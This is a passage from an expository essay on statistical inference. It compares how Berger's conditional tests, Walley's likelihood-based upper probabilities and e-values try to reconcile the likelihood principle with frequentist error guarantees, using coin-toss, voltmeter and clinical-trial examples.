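The same theory applies to a composite null only if the problem has a suitable symmetry, as it often does when the unknown quantity is a scale of measurement. Otherwise the test controls only an average Type I error, which Berger expects frequentists to have trouble accepting. He also reports that attempts to extend the method to more than two hypotheses have failed.

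When no alternative has been specified, Berger recommends a quick calibration of the p-value. It replaces B with −e·p·ln p, where e is about 2.718, and turns a p-value of 0.05 into a conditional error of at least 0.29. For the coin, it gives 0.34 under the 12-toss plan and 0.23 under the third-tail plan, so the stopping rule matters again. Both figures exceed the 0.17 obtained with θ = 3/4 as the alternative, which shows that the calibration is a lower bound only for certain kinds of alternative.

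### Does the method assume its answer?

Subhash Lele, a discussant of the 2003 paper, felt that Berger was "starting with an answer", the Bayesian one, and modifying frequentist methods until they produced it. Nancy Reid, another discussant, thought the proposed agreement essentially required Fisher to acknowledge that Jeffreys was correct.

The paper's comparison of conditioning statistics supports them. In its example, the observation x lies between 0 and 1. The null makes every value equally probable and the rival favours values near 0, so B = 2√x. Berger conditions on the larger of the two hypotheses' p-values, which is equivalent to the pairing above. Conditioning on the smaller one gives a Type I error of about 1/3 for x very close to 0, although such data overwhelmingly favour the rival. One of Kiefer's proposals gives an error rate near zero for accepting the null when the data favour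 it by only 2 to 1.

Each of these is a correct frequency within its group. Berger rejects the alternatives because he considers their results unreasonable, and says his error rates can never be counterintuitive because they must equal objective Bayesian ones. That argument will not persuade someone who doubts the Bayesian answer. He replies to Lele that he aimed to find out whether any method could satisfy both schools, and that such a method is essentially unique.

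Wolpert also defends the conditional test without using posteriors. In 1978 Lawrence Brown proposed a criterion that prefers tests with low error rates and, among tests with similar overall rates, those that better separate strong from weak evidence. The conditional test is best by this criterion when the two hypotheses are mirror images, like the means of −1 and +1. In other cases, we know only that no other test does better under both hypotheses. This is a stronger argument for frequentists, although it covers few of the problems they face.

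Mayo objected that the method does not keep error probabilities small, as Neyman's tests do. With 12 planned tosses, 8 or more heads favour θ = 3/4 over a fair coin, and a fair coin produces that many 19% of the time. Someone who wants a limit of 5% can reject the fair coin only when the reported error is at most 0.05, but this takes at least 11 heads, so the test loses as much power as one that requires a likelihood ratio of 20. Berger answered that his error rates come entirely from the sampling distribution, which is true but does not address Mayo's objection about how large the error probabilities are.

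Michael Lavine raised a problem specific to composite hypotheses. A client of his was comparing three ways a plant species might inherit its traits, two of which formed a natural category. One of these two had the highest likelihood and the other had the lowest. Averaging them therefore gives the category less support than its better-supported member, although the category must be true if that member is. Berger admits that the conditional frequentist approach may not be able to solve this problem.

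### Approximate agreement in large samples

Frequentists and Bayesians can also look for methods that nearly agree. For the two uniform observations, the two approaches agree exactly if the prior on θ is uniform. When r is at most 1/2, the posterior probability that the interval contains θ is r/(1−r), the same as the conditional coverage. Walley notes that results of this kind hold for location parameters, which shift a distribution without changing its shape, but can fail if the sample size depends on the observations.

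In other problems, statisticians look for a matching prior, one whose posterior intervals have nearly the stated coverage whatever the parameter value. In 1963, B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers proved that with one unknown parameter, the Jeffreys prior makes coverage approach the stated level fastest as the sample grows. For one-sided limits, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But the Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses it to match coverage violates the likelihood principle.

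Another approach starts from the likelihood alone. Take the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting value and the tested value, double it and take the square root. In large samples the result behaves like a standard normal variable. For the coin it is √(2 ln 4.8), or 1.77, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.038 under either plan. A second-order correction uses more of the sampling model, and the plans then separate:

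| One-sided result for a fair coin | 12-toss plan | Third-tail plan |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood approximation | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| With second-order correction | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Posterior with the Jeffreys prior | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Exact p-value, counting half the probability of the observed outcome | 0.046 | 0.026 |

Pierce and Bellio (2006), in *Effects of the reference set on frequentist inferences*, analysed how much such corrections depend on features of the experiment that do not affect the likelihood function, such as the stopping rule. One part of the correction allows for fitting nuisance parameters, and the stopping rule changes it only by an amount of order 1/n. The other part allows for limited information about the parameter of interest, and the stopping rule changes it by an amount of order 1/√n. The coin example has no nuisance parameter, so only the second part applies.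 With 1,200 tosses and the same likelihood ratio, the gap between the two corrected p-values would fall from 0.016 to about 0.001.

The censoring rule, which determines when researchers stop observing patients who are still alive, has an effect of only order 1/n on both parts, so it is safer to ignore than the stopping rule.

The nuisance-parameter part of the correction is often larger. In *Modern Likelihood-Frequentist Inference*, Pierce and Bellio analyse the survival of 35 cancer patients with five explanatory variables. The correction changes one p-value from 0.031 to 0.011, and about 90% of the change comes from nuisance parameters. In such a problem, most of the correction barely depends on the stopping rule.

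Walley considers agreement in large samples "of doubtful relevance" to finite ones, and for twelve tosses the difference between 0.042 and 0.026 matters to someone using a threshold of 0.03. A larger sample would not help with Armitage's rule of sampling until z reaches 1.96. The likelihood approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.05 whenever the researcher stops, but if the mean is zero, the chance of having stopped by then rises towards 1 as the sample grows. The approximation works for the third-tail plan because the length of the experiment becomes relatively predictable as the required number of tails grows. Under Armitage's rule the length never becomes predictable, and the approximation's error increases with the sample size.

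## Can one method satisfy both principles exactly?

Berger's conditional tests and the large-sample approximations come close to satisfying both principles, but their results still depend slightly on the stopping rule. Walley proved that a method can obey the LP exactly and be valid for samples of any size, but its conclusions must be very cautious. After the twelve tosses, his main method gives a fair coin a score of 0.44 under either plan, compared with p-values of 0.073 and 0.033.

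### Every experiment that could have produced the data

A method that obeys the LP gives the same scores whatever experiment produced the likelihood function, but its error rate depends on the experiment. To be valid, the method must therefore keep that rate within the limit under every sampling model that could have produced the observed likelihood function.

Walley uses an artificial experiment to show how much caution this requires. Suppose an experiment can only end in "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" equals the relative likelihood of θ after the twelve tosses. "Yes" is then certain if θ is 3/4 and has probability 0.21 if the coin is fair. The likelihood function for "yes" is proportional to the one for 9 heads and 3 tails, so under the LP both results must give the fair coin the same score. If that score were 0.05, a fair coin would receive it in 21% of these experiments,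 and the method would not be valid.

The argument works for any likelihood function. A valid method that obeys the LP can give a value a score of 0.05 only if the likelihood of the best-fitting value is at least 20 times as high. In an ordinary two-sided test of a normal mean, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 6.8.

### Five principles that reduce to one

Walley requires validity for scores up to a limit, γ, which he usually sets at 0.1. His paper states four other frequentist principles alongside it:

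- **Hypothesis testing:** any true hypothesis, including one that covers many values, scores α or less with probability at most α.
- **Strong set estimation:** the set of all values that score above α contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.
- **Weak set estimation:** a set also contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α if the hypothesis that the true value lies outside it always scores α or less.
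- **Conditional validity:** validity also holds among the outcomes that share a value of an ancillary statistic, whichever ancillary one chooses.

If a hypothesis never scores lower than any of its members, then hypothesis testing and strong set estimation are equivalent to validity, and weak set estimation follows. Suppose the hypothesis that the true value lies outside a set scores α or less. Then every value outside the set also scores α or less, so the set contains every value that scores above α.

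A valid method that obeys the LP is also conditionally valid. Conditioning on an ancillary statistic only multiplies the likelihood function by a constant, so the method gives the same scores in the conditional experiment as in the original one. Those scores are valid in the conditional experiment because the method is valid in every experiment. In Evans's example with two digits, a frequentist had to choose which digit to condition on. A valid method that obeys the LP keeps its guarantee given either digit, so its user doesn't have to choose.

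### A very large set of priors

Walley's first method starts with a prior Q and considers every prior of the form

(1 − ε)Q + εP,

where P can be any distribution. Each of these priors gives weight 1 − ε to Q and puts the remaining weight, ε, wherever P directs it. A hypothesis's score is its upper probability, the highest posterior probability that it receives from any prior in the set. Some Bayesians use similar sets because they are unsure which prior is right. Walley does not claim that any of his priors is plausible. He makes the set large enough to guarantee the error rate.

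The prior most favourable to a hypothesis A puts all the free weight on the member of A that fits the data best. Let L_A be the likelihood of that member, M the average likelihood over Q, and M_A the part of that average that comes from values in A. Then

upper probability of A = (M_A + δL_A) / (M + δL_A), where δ = ε/(1 − ε).

For the coin, take Q to be uniform and ε to be 10/19. The prior most favourable to a fair coin gives it a probability of 10/19 and spreads the other 9/19 evenly over all biases. The Bayes factor in favour of fairness is 0.698, so the score is

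(10 × 0.698) / (10 × 0.698 + 9) = 0.44.

A Bayesian who started at exactly one half got 0.41. The method can also report a lower probability, which is 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite hypothesis. For the hypothesis that θ is 1/2 or less, the lower probability is 0.01 and the upper probability is 0.46.

The proof of validity resembles the proof of the bound on misleading likelihood ratios:

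1. Let L be the likelihood of the true value. Its score is at least δL/(M + δL), so it can be α or less only if L is at most M · α/(δ(1 − α)).
2. L is the probability of the observed outcome under the true value, and M is its probability if someone first draws θ from Q. Add up both sides over all the outcomes for which the true value scores α or less. The left side becomes the probability of such a score. The right side is at most α/(δ(1 − α)), because the values of M add up to 1 over all outcomes.
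3. This limit is no larger than α if δ is at least 1/(1 − α). For that to hold for every α up to γ, δ must be at least 1/(1 − γ), which means that ε must be at least 1/(2 − γ).

The proof places no condition on outcomes that did not occur, so it covers every sampling model. With γ = 0.1, the smallest permissible ε is 10/19. Walley finds that other small values of γ make little difference. Requiring validity for all scores up to 1, however, would make ε equal to 1. Q would then have no weight, and every hypothesis that could have produced the data would score 1.

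The condition on ε cannot be weakened when θ can take a continuous range of values. For any bounded likelihood function and any continuous Q, a smaller ε violates validity under some sampling model that could have produced that function. Suppose, for example, that an experiment gives "yes" 5% of the time if the coin is fair and always gives "yes" otherwise. With ε = 1/2, a "yes" gives the fair coin a score of 1/21, or 0.048, which is too low because a fair coin produces this result 5% of the time. With ε = 10/19, the score is 1/19, or 0.053, which is high enough. Berger's conditional error rate has the same small defect when the reader does not know the stopping rule, because it equals Walley's score with ε = 1/2.

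If θ has only a few possible values, a smaller ε is enough. For r values and a uniform Q, the condition is

ε ≥ (r − 2 + γ) / ((r − 1)(2 − γ)).

With γ = 0.1, the free weight is 1/19 for two values and 0.29 for three. Less free weight is necessary because Q already gives each value a prior probability of 1/r. In every case, the most favourable prior gives the value a total probability of 10/19. If the coin can only have θ = 1/2 or θ = 3/4, a fair coin scores 0.19 after the twelve tosses. Walley and Moral (1999), in *Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function*, had already found a rule for finitely many values that satisfies both principles.

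### The price of caution

With a continuous Q and γ = 0.1, a value scores 0.05 only when the Bayes factor against it is 190/9, or about 21. Comparing this with 6.8 for the ordinary test understates the difference, because the 6.8 compares the tested value with the best-fitting one, while the 21 compares it with an average over Q, which can't exceed the likelihood of the best-fitting value.

Suppose 100 observations are planned from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and Q is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When z is 1.96, the p-value for the hypothesis that the mean is zero is 0.05, but Walley's score is 0.63. The score falls to 0.05 only when z reaches 3.29. If the true mean is 0.28, the ordinary test rejects a mean of zero 80% of the time, and Walley's method rejects it 31% of the time.

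The coin example is similar. Suppose that after every fourth toss, exactly three quarters of the tosses so far are heads. A two-sided test with the number of tosses fixed in advance needs 20 tosses to reject fairness at the 5% level, while Walley's method with a uniform Q needs 40 to give fairness a score of 0.05 or less.

His confidence intervals are wide for the same reason. For a normal mean with a normal Q, the 95% interval extends at least 2.45 standard errors on each side of the average, compared with 1.96 for the usual interval. In one of his examples, with ten observations and an average some way from the centre of Q, it extends 3.58 standard errors. This number also grows slowly with the sample size. Some growth is unavoidable, because Armitage's researcher could otherwise keep sampling until the interval excluded the true mean.

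*Coherent frequentism*, a 2009 paper, criticizes the first method because its coverage tends to be much higher than the stated level. For a fair coin, Walley's 95% interval excludes 1/2 only 0.6% of the time under the 12-toss plan and 0.07% of the time under the plan to stop at the third tail. But someone who keeps tossing until the interval excludes 1/2 succeeds about 4% of the time. The interval has to be wide enough for that plan too, because under the LP it can't depend on the stopping rule.

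Walley accepts that his methods have low power, but he argues that frequentists and a wide range of Bayesians can agree on any conclusion the methods support. A low score is therefore impressive, but most experiments of ordinary size will not produce one.

### A simpler score

Walley's second method scores each value by dividing its likelihood by the average likelihood over Q. A hypothesis that covers many values gets the highest score among them. For a single value, the score is the Bayes factor in its favour, which is 0.70 for the fair coin. Martin points out that the reciprocal of this score is an e-value.

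This score is valid for every α up to 1, by the bound on misleading likelihood ratios with the average over Q as the rival, so the second method needs no γ. Scores can exceed 1, as the score of θ = 3/4 does here, but replacing them with 1 does not affect validity.

The two methods differ little when the evidence is strong. A score of 0.05 requires a Bayes factor of 20 with the second method and 21 with the first. The two methods give identical 95% confidence sets if γ is 0.05 in the first. Walley still prefers the first method, because its scores come from a set of priors and so satisfy stronger rules of consistency for betting. Someone who used these scores to set odds would also be safe from Buehler's gambler, because the method's 95% credible sets have no relevant subsets with coverage below 95%.

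With finitely many values, the second method can divide by the average likelihood of the values not under test. If there are only two values, the score is the likelihood ratio.

### Choosing Q

Both methods are valid for any Q that the researcher chooses before seeing the data. The coin example suggests that this choice can make a substantial difference to the first method. A fair coin scores 0.44 if Q is uniform, 0.19 if Q puts all its weight on θ = 3/4, and 1 if Q puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. Walley says that the choice makes little difference, because the sets of priors are so large that any two of them overlap. Any two of the coin's scores are compatible in that neither rules out the other, but a researcher who wants to detect a bias has good reason to care which Q she uses.

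Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals*, call the same confidence sets support intervals. Such an interval contains every value whose Bayes factor, compared with a prior, is at least k. With k = 1/20, it keeps at least 95% coverage even under optional stopping. They find that a well-chosen normal prior gives a narrower interval than a poorly chosen one, although the difference mostly disappears in large samples.

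Their main example is a trial of dexamethasone in patients hospitalized with Covid-19. It measured the effect on a scale where zero means no effect and negative numbers mean fewer deaths. The ordinary 95% interval runs from −0.29 to −0.07. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 2, the support interval for k = 1/10 runs from −0.37 to 0. The interval for k = 1/20 is slightly wider, so it includes zero. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.2 instead, the interval would exclude zero. The conclusion can therefore depend on Q even in a large trial. A frequentist may regard this as a matter of power, like the choice of a test statistic, but her result now depends on a prior.

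The free weight also has the odd effect of giving every exact value of θ an upper probability of at least 10/19 before the first toss. These numbers make no sense as degrees of belief, because infinitely many values cannot each have a probability above one half. Walley interprets them as a refusal to bet against any exact value except at better than even odds. The refusal is reasonable for θ = 1/2, but few people would hesitate to bet against θ = 0.731. The error guarantee still holds, because it concerns only low scores, but a score of 0.44 means little on its own, since the fair coin started at 0.53.

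### Ruling out some stopping rules

Martin (2022) raises a further objection, about efficiency, in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*. He asks why an analyst who knows the stopping rule should accept a wider interval that also allows for all the others. Someone who knows that the plan was to toss the coin 12 times gains nothing from protection against a researcher who keeps tossing until the coin looks biased. Martin also conjectured that no method could satisfy the LP and be valid for scores all the way up to 1. Walley's second method does both, so the conjecture is false, but the objection about efficiency remains.

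Walley's own remedy is to keep the LP and weaken the frequentist requirement. For data such as coin tosses, he recommends the imprecise beta model, a much smaller set of priors with densities proportional to

θ^(t−1) (1−θ)^(−t), for every t between 0 and 1.

Each of these priors has about as much influence as one extra toss. After the twelve tosses, the highest posterior probability that θ is 1/2 or less is 0.073, which is exactly the p-value for the 12-toss plan. The method also gives 0.073 under the third-tail plan, because the set of priors does not depend on the plan.

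The result is valid for one-sided hypotheses under every monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever it stops at some number of heads and tails, it would also stop at any larger number of either or both. Both plans for the coin qualify. We can see why 0.073 is high enough by imagining that the experiment is repeated with a fair coin, and that tossing continues to 12 tosses if the rule stops earlier. Walley shows that if the first 12 tosses contain fewer than nine heads, the rule must stop the repetition with at most nine heads and at least three tails. That outcome is no stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than the original data. Stronger evidence therefore requires at least nine heads in the first 12 tosses, which has a probability of 0.073.

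| Method | Score of "θ is 1/2 or less" | 95% interval for θ | Stopping rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large set of priors | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.97 | All |
| Normalized likelihood | 0.70 | 0.34 to 0.97 | All |
| Imprecise beta model | 0.073 | 0.43 to 0.95 | Monotone |

The gain in power is large, but the model doesn't control error in the case Armitage thought mattered most, when a researcher stops as soon as the heads are significantly ahead. She would stop after five heads in a row but not at five heads and five tails, so her rule is not monotone. If she is willing to toss for long enough, she is certain to bring the score of a fair coin below 0.05. The model also gives every exact value of θ an upper probability of zero, so it can't test whether a coin is exactly fair. Walley suggests similar sets of priors for other one-parameter problems, and these have error guarantees for one-sided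 conclusions from samples of fixed size.

The more cautious methods are most useful when nobody agrees on how to account for the design. Walley discusses a clinical trial that raised the probability of assigning patients to whichever treatment was doing better. The new treatment succeeded in all eleven patients who received it, and the standard treatment failed in the only patient who received it. Statisticians who knew the design proposed p-values from 0.00049 to 0.62 for the hypothesis that the new treatment was no better, depending on the test statistic and on what they held fixed. A Bayesian with uniform priors for both success rates would give that hypothesis a probability of 0.011, which Walley considers unreasonably low when only one patient had the standard treatment. His first method gives the hypothesis a score of 0.47, so the trial provides no strong evidence that the new treatment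 is better.

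## Do e-values respect the likelihood principle?

Only some e-values satisfy the LP exactly, but all of them limit Type I errors. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so large values count against the null. The Bayes factor of 1.43 against a fair coin is an e-value that satisfies the LP. Other e-values are only loosely related to the likelihood function and can change with the stopping rule.

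### Betting against a hypothesis

A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each toss of a coin at even odds. If she suspects that θ is 3/4, she puts three quarters of her money on heads and the rest on tails. Each head multiplies her capital by 1.5 and each tail halves it, so 9 heads and 3 tails leave her with $4.81, the likelihood ratio for θ = 3/4 against a fair coin. If she has no bias in mind, she can learn from the tosses by putting a fraction (h + 1)/(n + 2) of her money on heads after h heads in n tosses. The same 9 heads and 3 tails, in any order, then leave her with $1.43, the Bayes factor with a uniform prior.

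If the coin is fair, neither strategy makes money on average. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the gambler's capital as a measure of evidence. The more she wins at the odds a hypothesis sets, the more reason there is to doubt it. An e-value is the payoff of a $1 bet in such a game. An e-process tracks her capital over time, and its value when she stops is an e-value, even if she uses the data so far to decide when to stop.

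By Ville's inequality, her capital has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α if the null is true. A researcher who rejects the null when an e-process reaches 20 therefore makes a Type I error at most 5% of the time, even if she never settled on a stopping rule. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. An e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of the studies, compared with 37.6% for stopping at the first p-value below 0.05.

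### Null hypotheses with unknown parts

The gambler's $4.81 is also evidence against the composite hypothesis that θ is 1/2 or less, because each toss multiplies her capital by θ + 1/2 on average, which is at most 1 for every such θ. Most composite hypotheses require a more general method, in which she plays a separate game against each distribution in the null. The e-process is her lowest capital in any of these games.

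*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a way to construct an e-value whenever one can calculate the highest likelihood the null allows. One version averages the likelihood over a prior on the alternative and divides by that maximum. If the null is true, the maximum is at least as high as the likelihood of the true distribution. The e-value is therefore at most the ratio of the averaged likelihood to the true distribution's likelihood, and that ratio has an expected value of at most 1.

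In Walley's clinical trial, for example, the new treatment had eleven successes and no failures, and the standard treatment had one failure. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is no better than the standard one.

1. With uniform priors for the two success rates, the average likelihood is 1/12 × 1/2, or 0.0417.
2. The null fits best when both success rates are 11/12. Its likelihood is then (11/12)¹¹ × 1/12, or 0.0320.
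3. The e-value is 0.0417/0.0320, or 1.3.

The trial's changing assignment probabilities multiply both likelihoods, so they cancel in the e-value, and the disagreement over how to allow for them doesn't affect it. But an e-value of 1.3 is hardly any evidence that the new treatment is better.

In another version, the researcher uses half the data to choose a rival and the other half to compare it with the null. Wasserman and colleagues used this method to test whether data came from one normal distribution or a mixture of two, a problem where the usual likelihood ratio test has no tractable threshold. With 200 observations and a permitted error rate of 10%, the actual rate was near zero. A bootstrap test, which estimates its threshold by simulating data from the fitted null, had more power, but there is no proof that it controls error. For the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions,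 the split method's confidence region has about twice the radius of the standard one.

### The strict and the loose principle

Chugg and colleagues distinguish two versions of the LP. Under the strict version, which is the one used so far, proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence. An e-value satisfies this version if it uses only the likelihood function and a prior chosen without regard to the sampling plan. Universal inference with a prior on the alternative meets this condition.

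The definition of an e-value does not require it, however. Any p-value p can be converted into the e-value 1/(2√p), for example, because the average of 1/(2√p) is 1 when p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and lower when p tends to be larger. Converted p-values still depend on the plan:

| E-value against a fair coin | 12-toss plan | Third-tail plan |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for θ = 3/4, named in advance | 4.81 | 4.81 |
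| Bayes factor with a uniform prior | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Converted one-sided p-value | 1.85 | 2.76 |

Splitting the data can violate the LP even when the sampling plan is fixed. Suppose we use the first six of twelve planned tosses to estimate θ and the last six to test it. If the first six contain 4 heads, the rival is θ = 2/3, and 5 heads in the last six give an e-value of 2.8. If the first six contain 5 heads and the last six contain 4, the e-value is 0.86. Both records have 9 heads and 3 tails, so this method violates even the sufficiency principle.

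Combining studies raises a similar problem. If two laboratories each toss the coin six times and get 4 and 5 heads, their uniform-prior e-values are 0.61 and 1.52. The product, 0.93, is a valid e-value, but a single laboratory that made all twelve tosses would have reported 1.43. The product matches 1.43 only if the second laboratory uses the first one's posterior as its prior.

Under the loose version, the evidence has to equal, or be no greater than, a likelihood ratio with a member of the null in the denominator. Every e-value E complies. Take any distribution P in the null, with probabilities p(x), and let m be the expected value of E under P. If m is positive, define

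q(x) = p(x) · E(x) / m.

These numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they are the probabilities of some distribution Q. Rearranging gives

E(x) = m · q(x)/p(x) ≤ q(x)/p(x),

because m is at most 1. If m is zero, E is zero for every outcome that P allows, and any Q will do.

The proof is correct, but it shows less about the LP than the name "loose likelihood principle" suggests. Conversely, if a single Q bounds a non-negative statistic in this way for each P, the statistic's expected value is at most 1, so it is an e-value. The loose principle therefore restates the definition of an e-value. It also allows a different Q for each sampling plan, which is why the converted p-values comply even though they give 1.85 under one plan and 2.76 under the other. Only the strict version is useful to someone who accepts the LP because she thinks the stopping rule is irrelevant.

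Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with other measures of evidence on 21 criteria. Four of their rows bear on the conflict between the LP and reliability:

| Measure | Strict LP | Loose LP | Error rates | Optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | No | No | Yes | No |
| Likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximised likelihood ratio | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
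| Bayes factor, subjective prior | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but without error rates |
| Bayes factor, default prior | No | Partly | No | No |
| All e-values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least some e-values | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The maximised likelihood ratio's entry in the loose column seems too favourable. The alternative it uses changes with the outcome, so no single Q provides the bound.

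The answer for all e-values under optional stopping is "no" because not every e-value comes from an e-process. *The E-Posterior* (2023) explains that an e-value designed for one fixed sample gives no protection if the researcher chooses when to stop. If she recalculates 1/(2√p) after every normally distributed observation, she is certain to reach 20 eventually, because that takes only a p-value of 0.000625.

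### The voltmeter again

Chugg and colleagues mark even the best e-values as only partly satisfying the strict LP because of Pratt's voltmeter example. A likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses needs only the probability of the event the engineer observed, so it doesn't matter what a working high-range meter would have shown in other cases. But an e-process is defined for a specified stream of observations, and a broken meter changes that stream. Chugg and colleagues leave open whether e-processes for composite hypotheses can be defined for events alone.

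E-values from universal inference with a prior seem to respect the likelihood principle, at least when the outcomes are discrete. When the engineer learns that an event has occurred, the e-value is the event's average probability under the alternative divided by the highest probability that any member of the null gives it. By the same argument as before, the expected value of this ratio under the null is at most 1 in every experiment that could have produced the event. Walley's proof for his second method already covered every sampling model in this way.

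The problem does arise for e-values that do not come from a likelihood function. Suppose the null says only that the tubes average 84 volts, and a gambler bets that they average less. She doesn't need to model the distribution, as long as the voltages lie in a known range. Her payoff rises as the reading falls, and it averages $1 if the null is true. But if the high-range meter is broken, any voltage above 100 appears as 100. This lowers the average reading, so her bet is profitable on average even when the null is true. She therefore needs to know whether the high-range meter worked, even if every reading was far below 100.

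### What it costs to allow any stopping time

Suppose the null is that a normal mean is zero, the standard deviation is 1 and the alternative has a standard normal prior. After 100 observations, the e-value reaches 20 when z is about 3.3, almost the same cutoff as with Walley's first method. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has a cutoff of 1.96, and would give a p-value of about 0.001 when z is 3.3. A prior that favours smaller effects lowers the e-value's cutoff a little, but no normal prior centred on zero brings it below about 3.0 for this sample size.

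Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, report how much power is lost with 100 observations and a true mean of 0.3. A one-sided z-test rejects a mean of zero 91% of the time. A test that rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 at any point does so 79% of the time, even if the researcher specified 0.3 as the alternative in advance. If she has to estimate the alternative as the data come in, the figure falls to 47%.

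*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that adding a random element recovers some of this power. For example, a researcher whose final e-value is 10 can reject with probability 1/2 and keep the error rate within 5%. This raises the power from 79% to 84%. But two researchers with identical data may then reach different conclusions by chance, which violates the LP in a new way.

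A test that remains valid at every stopping time can need no more observations on average than a fixed-sample test. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average time a likelihood ratio takes to reach a threshold is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log ratio. If the true mean is 0.3 and the analyst specified that value in advance, the ratio reaches 20 after about 70 observations on average. The z-test always uses 100 and misses the effect 9% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues report that e-processes need about as many observations on average as a fixed-sample test with the same power, or fewer. But confidence intervals that remain valid at every stopping time tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary ones.

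### Free validity and adaptive trials

Koning and van Meer prove that a researcher can make a fixed-sample test valid at every stopping time without losing power at the planned sample size. As the data come in, the researcher calculates the probability under the null, given the results so far, that the planned test will reject. For a simple null, dividing this probability by α gives an e-process. At the planned sample size, the e-process equals 1/α if the test rejects and zero otherwise.

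This method violates the LP because its e-process depends on how many tosses the researcher planned, even when the observed tosses are the same. Suppose the first 12 tosses give 9 heads. If the researcher planned 12 tosses, a one-sided 5% test rejects a fair coin only if there are at least 10 heads, so the e-process is 0. If the researcher planned 20, the test requires at least 15 heads. A fair coin has a 14.5% chance of giving the 6 more heads needed in the remaining 8 tosses, so the e-process is 2.9.

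A gambler who reaches zero also can't recover, so evidence that arrives after the planned end can't increase her wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and avoid e-processes that allow it. The extra power therefore comes from concentrating on one planned sample size, which a method that gives the same answer under every plan cannot do.

Clinical trial designers have used similar methods for more than 30 years. In an adaptive design, the first stage determines an error level for the second, and the organizers can then change the sample size or the test as long as they keep to that level. Suppose the organizers reject the null if the product of the two stages' p-values is at most 0.0087, which gives an overall error rate of 5%. If the first p-value is 0.10, they reject the null only if the second is at most 0.087.

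Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that this is equivalent to betting with e-values. A $1 bet becomes $1.74 (0.087/0.05) after the first stage, then $20 after the second if the trial rejects the null and $0 if it doesn't. Conversely, any test that multiplies e-values from successive stages can be rewritten as an adaptive design.

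The two approaches can produce the same tests, but their users usually choose different ones. Adaptive designs aim to use the full 5% error rate. E-value methods usually leave some of it unused, because final capital of $10 or $100 is informative in itself and a later study can add to it. Brannath and Fischer prove that a method with this flexibility must leave some unused. If the e-value from the first stage can exceed 20, a test that rejects at 20 has a true error rate below 5%. A trial with a fixed error level can therefore gain power from an adaptive design when the exact null distribution is known. But if the design combines p-values from separate stages, its conclusion may depend on where one stage ended and the next began, which the LP does not allow.

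### Choosing the significance level afterwards

Researchers who planned to test at 0.05 often report a striking result as significant at 0.01 or 0.001. To see what this does to the error guarantee, count each false rejection as 1/α, so that errors at stricter levels weigh more. A test at one fixed level then has an average penalty of at most 1 when the null is true. Someone who reports the strictest of these three levels that her p-value meets has an average penalty of up to

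0.04 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.7.

With an e-value E, the strictest level she can claim is 1/E, so the penalty is at most E and averages at most 1. She can therefore choose the level after seeing the data, for any reason. Chugg and colleagues report that the only p-values with this property are reciprocals of e-values. The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary error rate because it limits the average penalty, not the chance of error among results reported at a particular level.

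Brannath and Fischer give a case where this would be useful. Two treatments for the same disease are tested, and one turns out to have more side effects. A regulator would reasonably want stronger evidence that that treatment works, but nobody could have set the level before knowing about the side effects.

### Which bet, and what a losing bet means

After the twelve tosses, a gambler who bet on θ = 3/4 has $4.81 and one who used the uniform prior has $1.43. One who bet on θ = 1/4 has less than a cent, and one who never bet still has $1. All four amounts are valid e-values against a fair coin, so the e-value depends on the choice of bet as well as the data. Chugg and colleagues accept this as a drawback but reply that p-values depend on the choice of test statistic and Bayes factors on the choice of prior.

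When the alternative is clear, the usual advice is to maximize the expected logarithm of the capital under that alternative, which makes the capital grow fastest over many rounds. Against a simple null, the best bet is then the likelihood ratio. There are several ways to extend this rule to a composite alternative, and they can give very different e-values. There is less agreement about these extensions than there is among frequentists about power.

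This freedom does not violate the strict LP, because someone who keeps the same bet gets the same answer from proportional likelihood functions. But it means that readers, who can ignore the reason for stopping, need to be sure that the researcher chose each bet before seeing its outcome. If the researcher chose θ = 3/4 because 9 of the 12 tosses were heads, 4.81 is not an e-value. An editor can check when the bets were chosen more easily than she can check a stopping rule, because a researcher can register a prior or betting strategy before the study but cannot list every event that might end it.

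A small e-value is harder to interpret. The gambler who bet on θ = 1/4 lost nearly everything, which favours a fair coin over that bias by about 152 to 1 but does not show that the coin is fair. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects that testing with e-values relies on an arbitrary α and cannot properly express evidence for the null. The first objection applies only to people who use a threshold, since one can report the e-value itself. The second is correct for e-values in general, because a small value supports the null only against the alternative that was bet on, and only if that alternative is a serious hypothesis.

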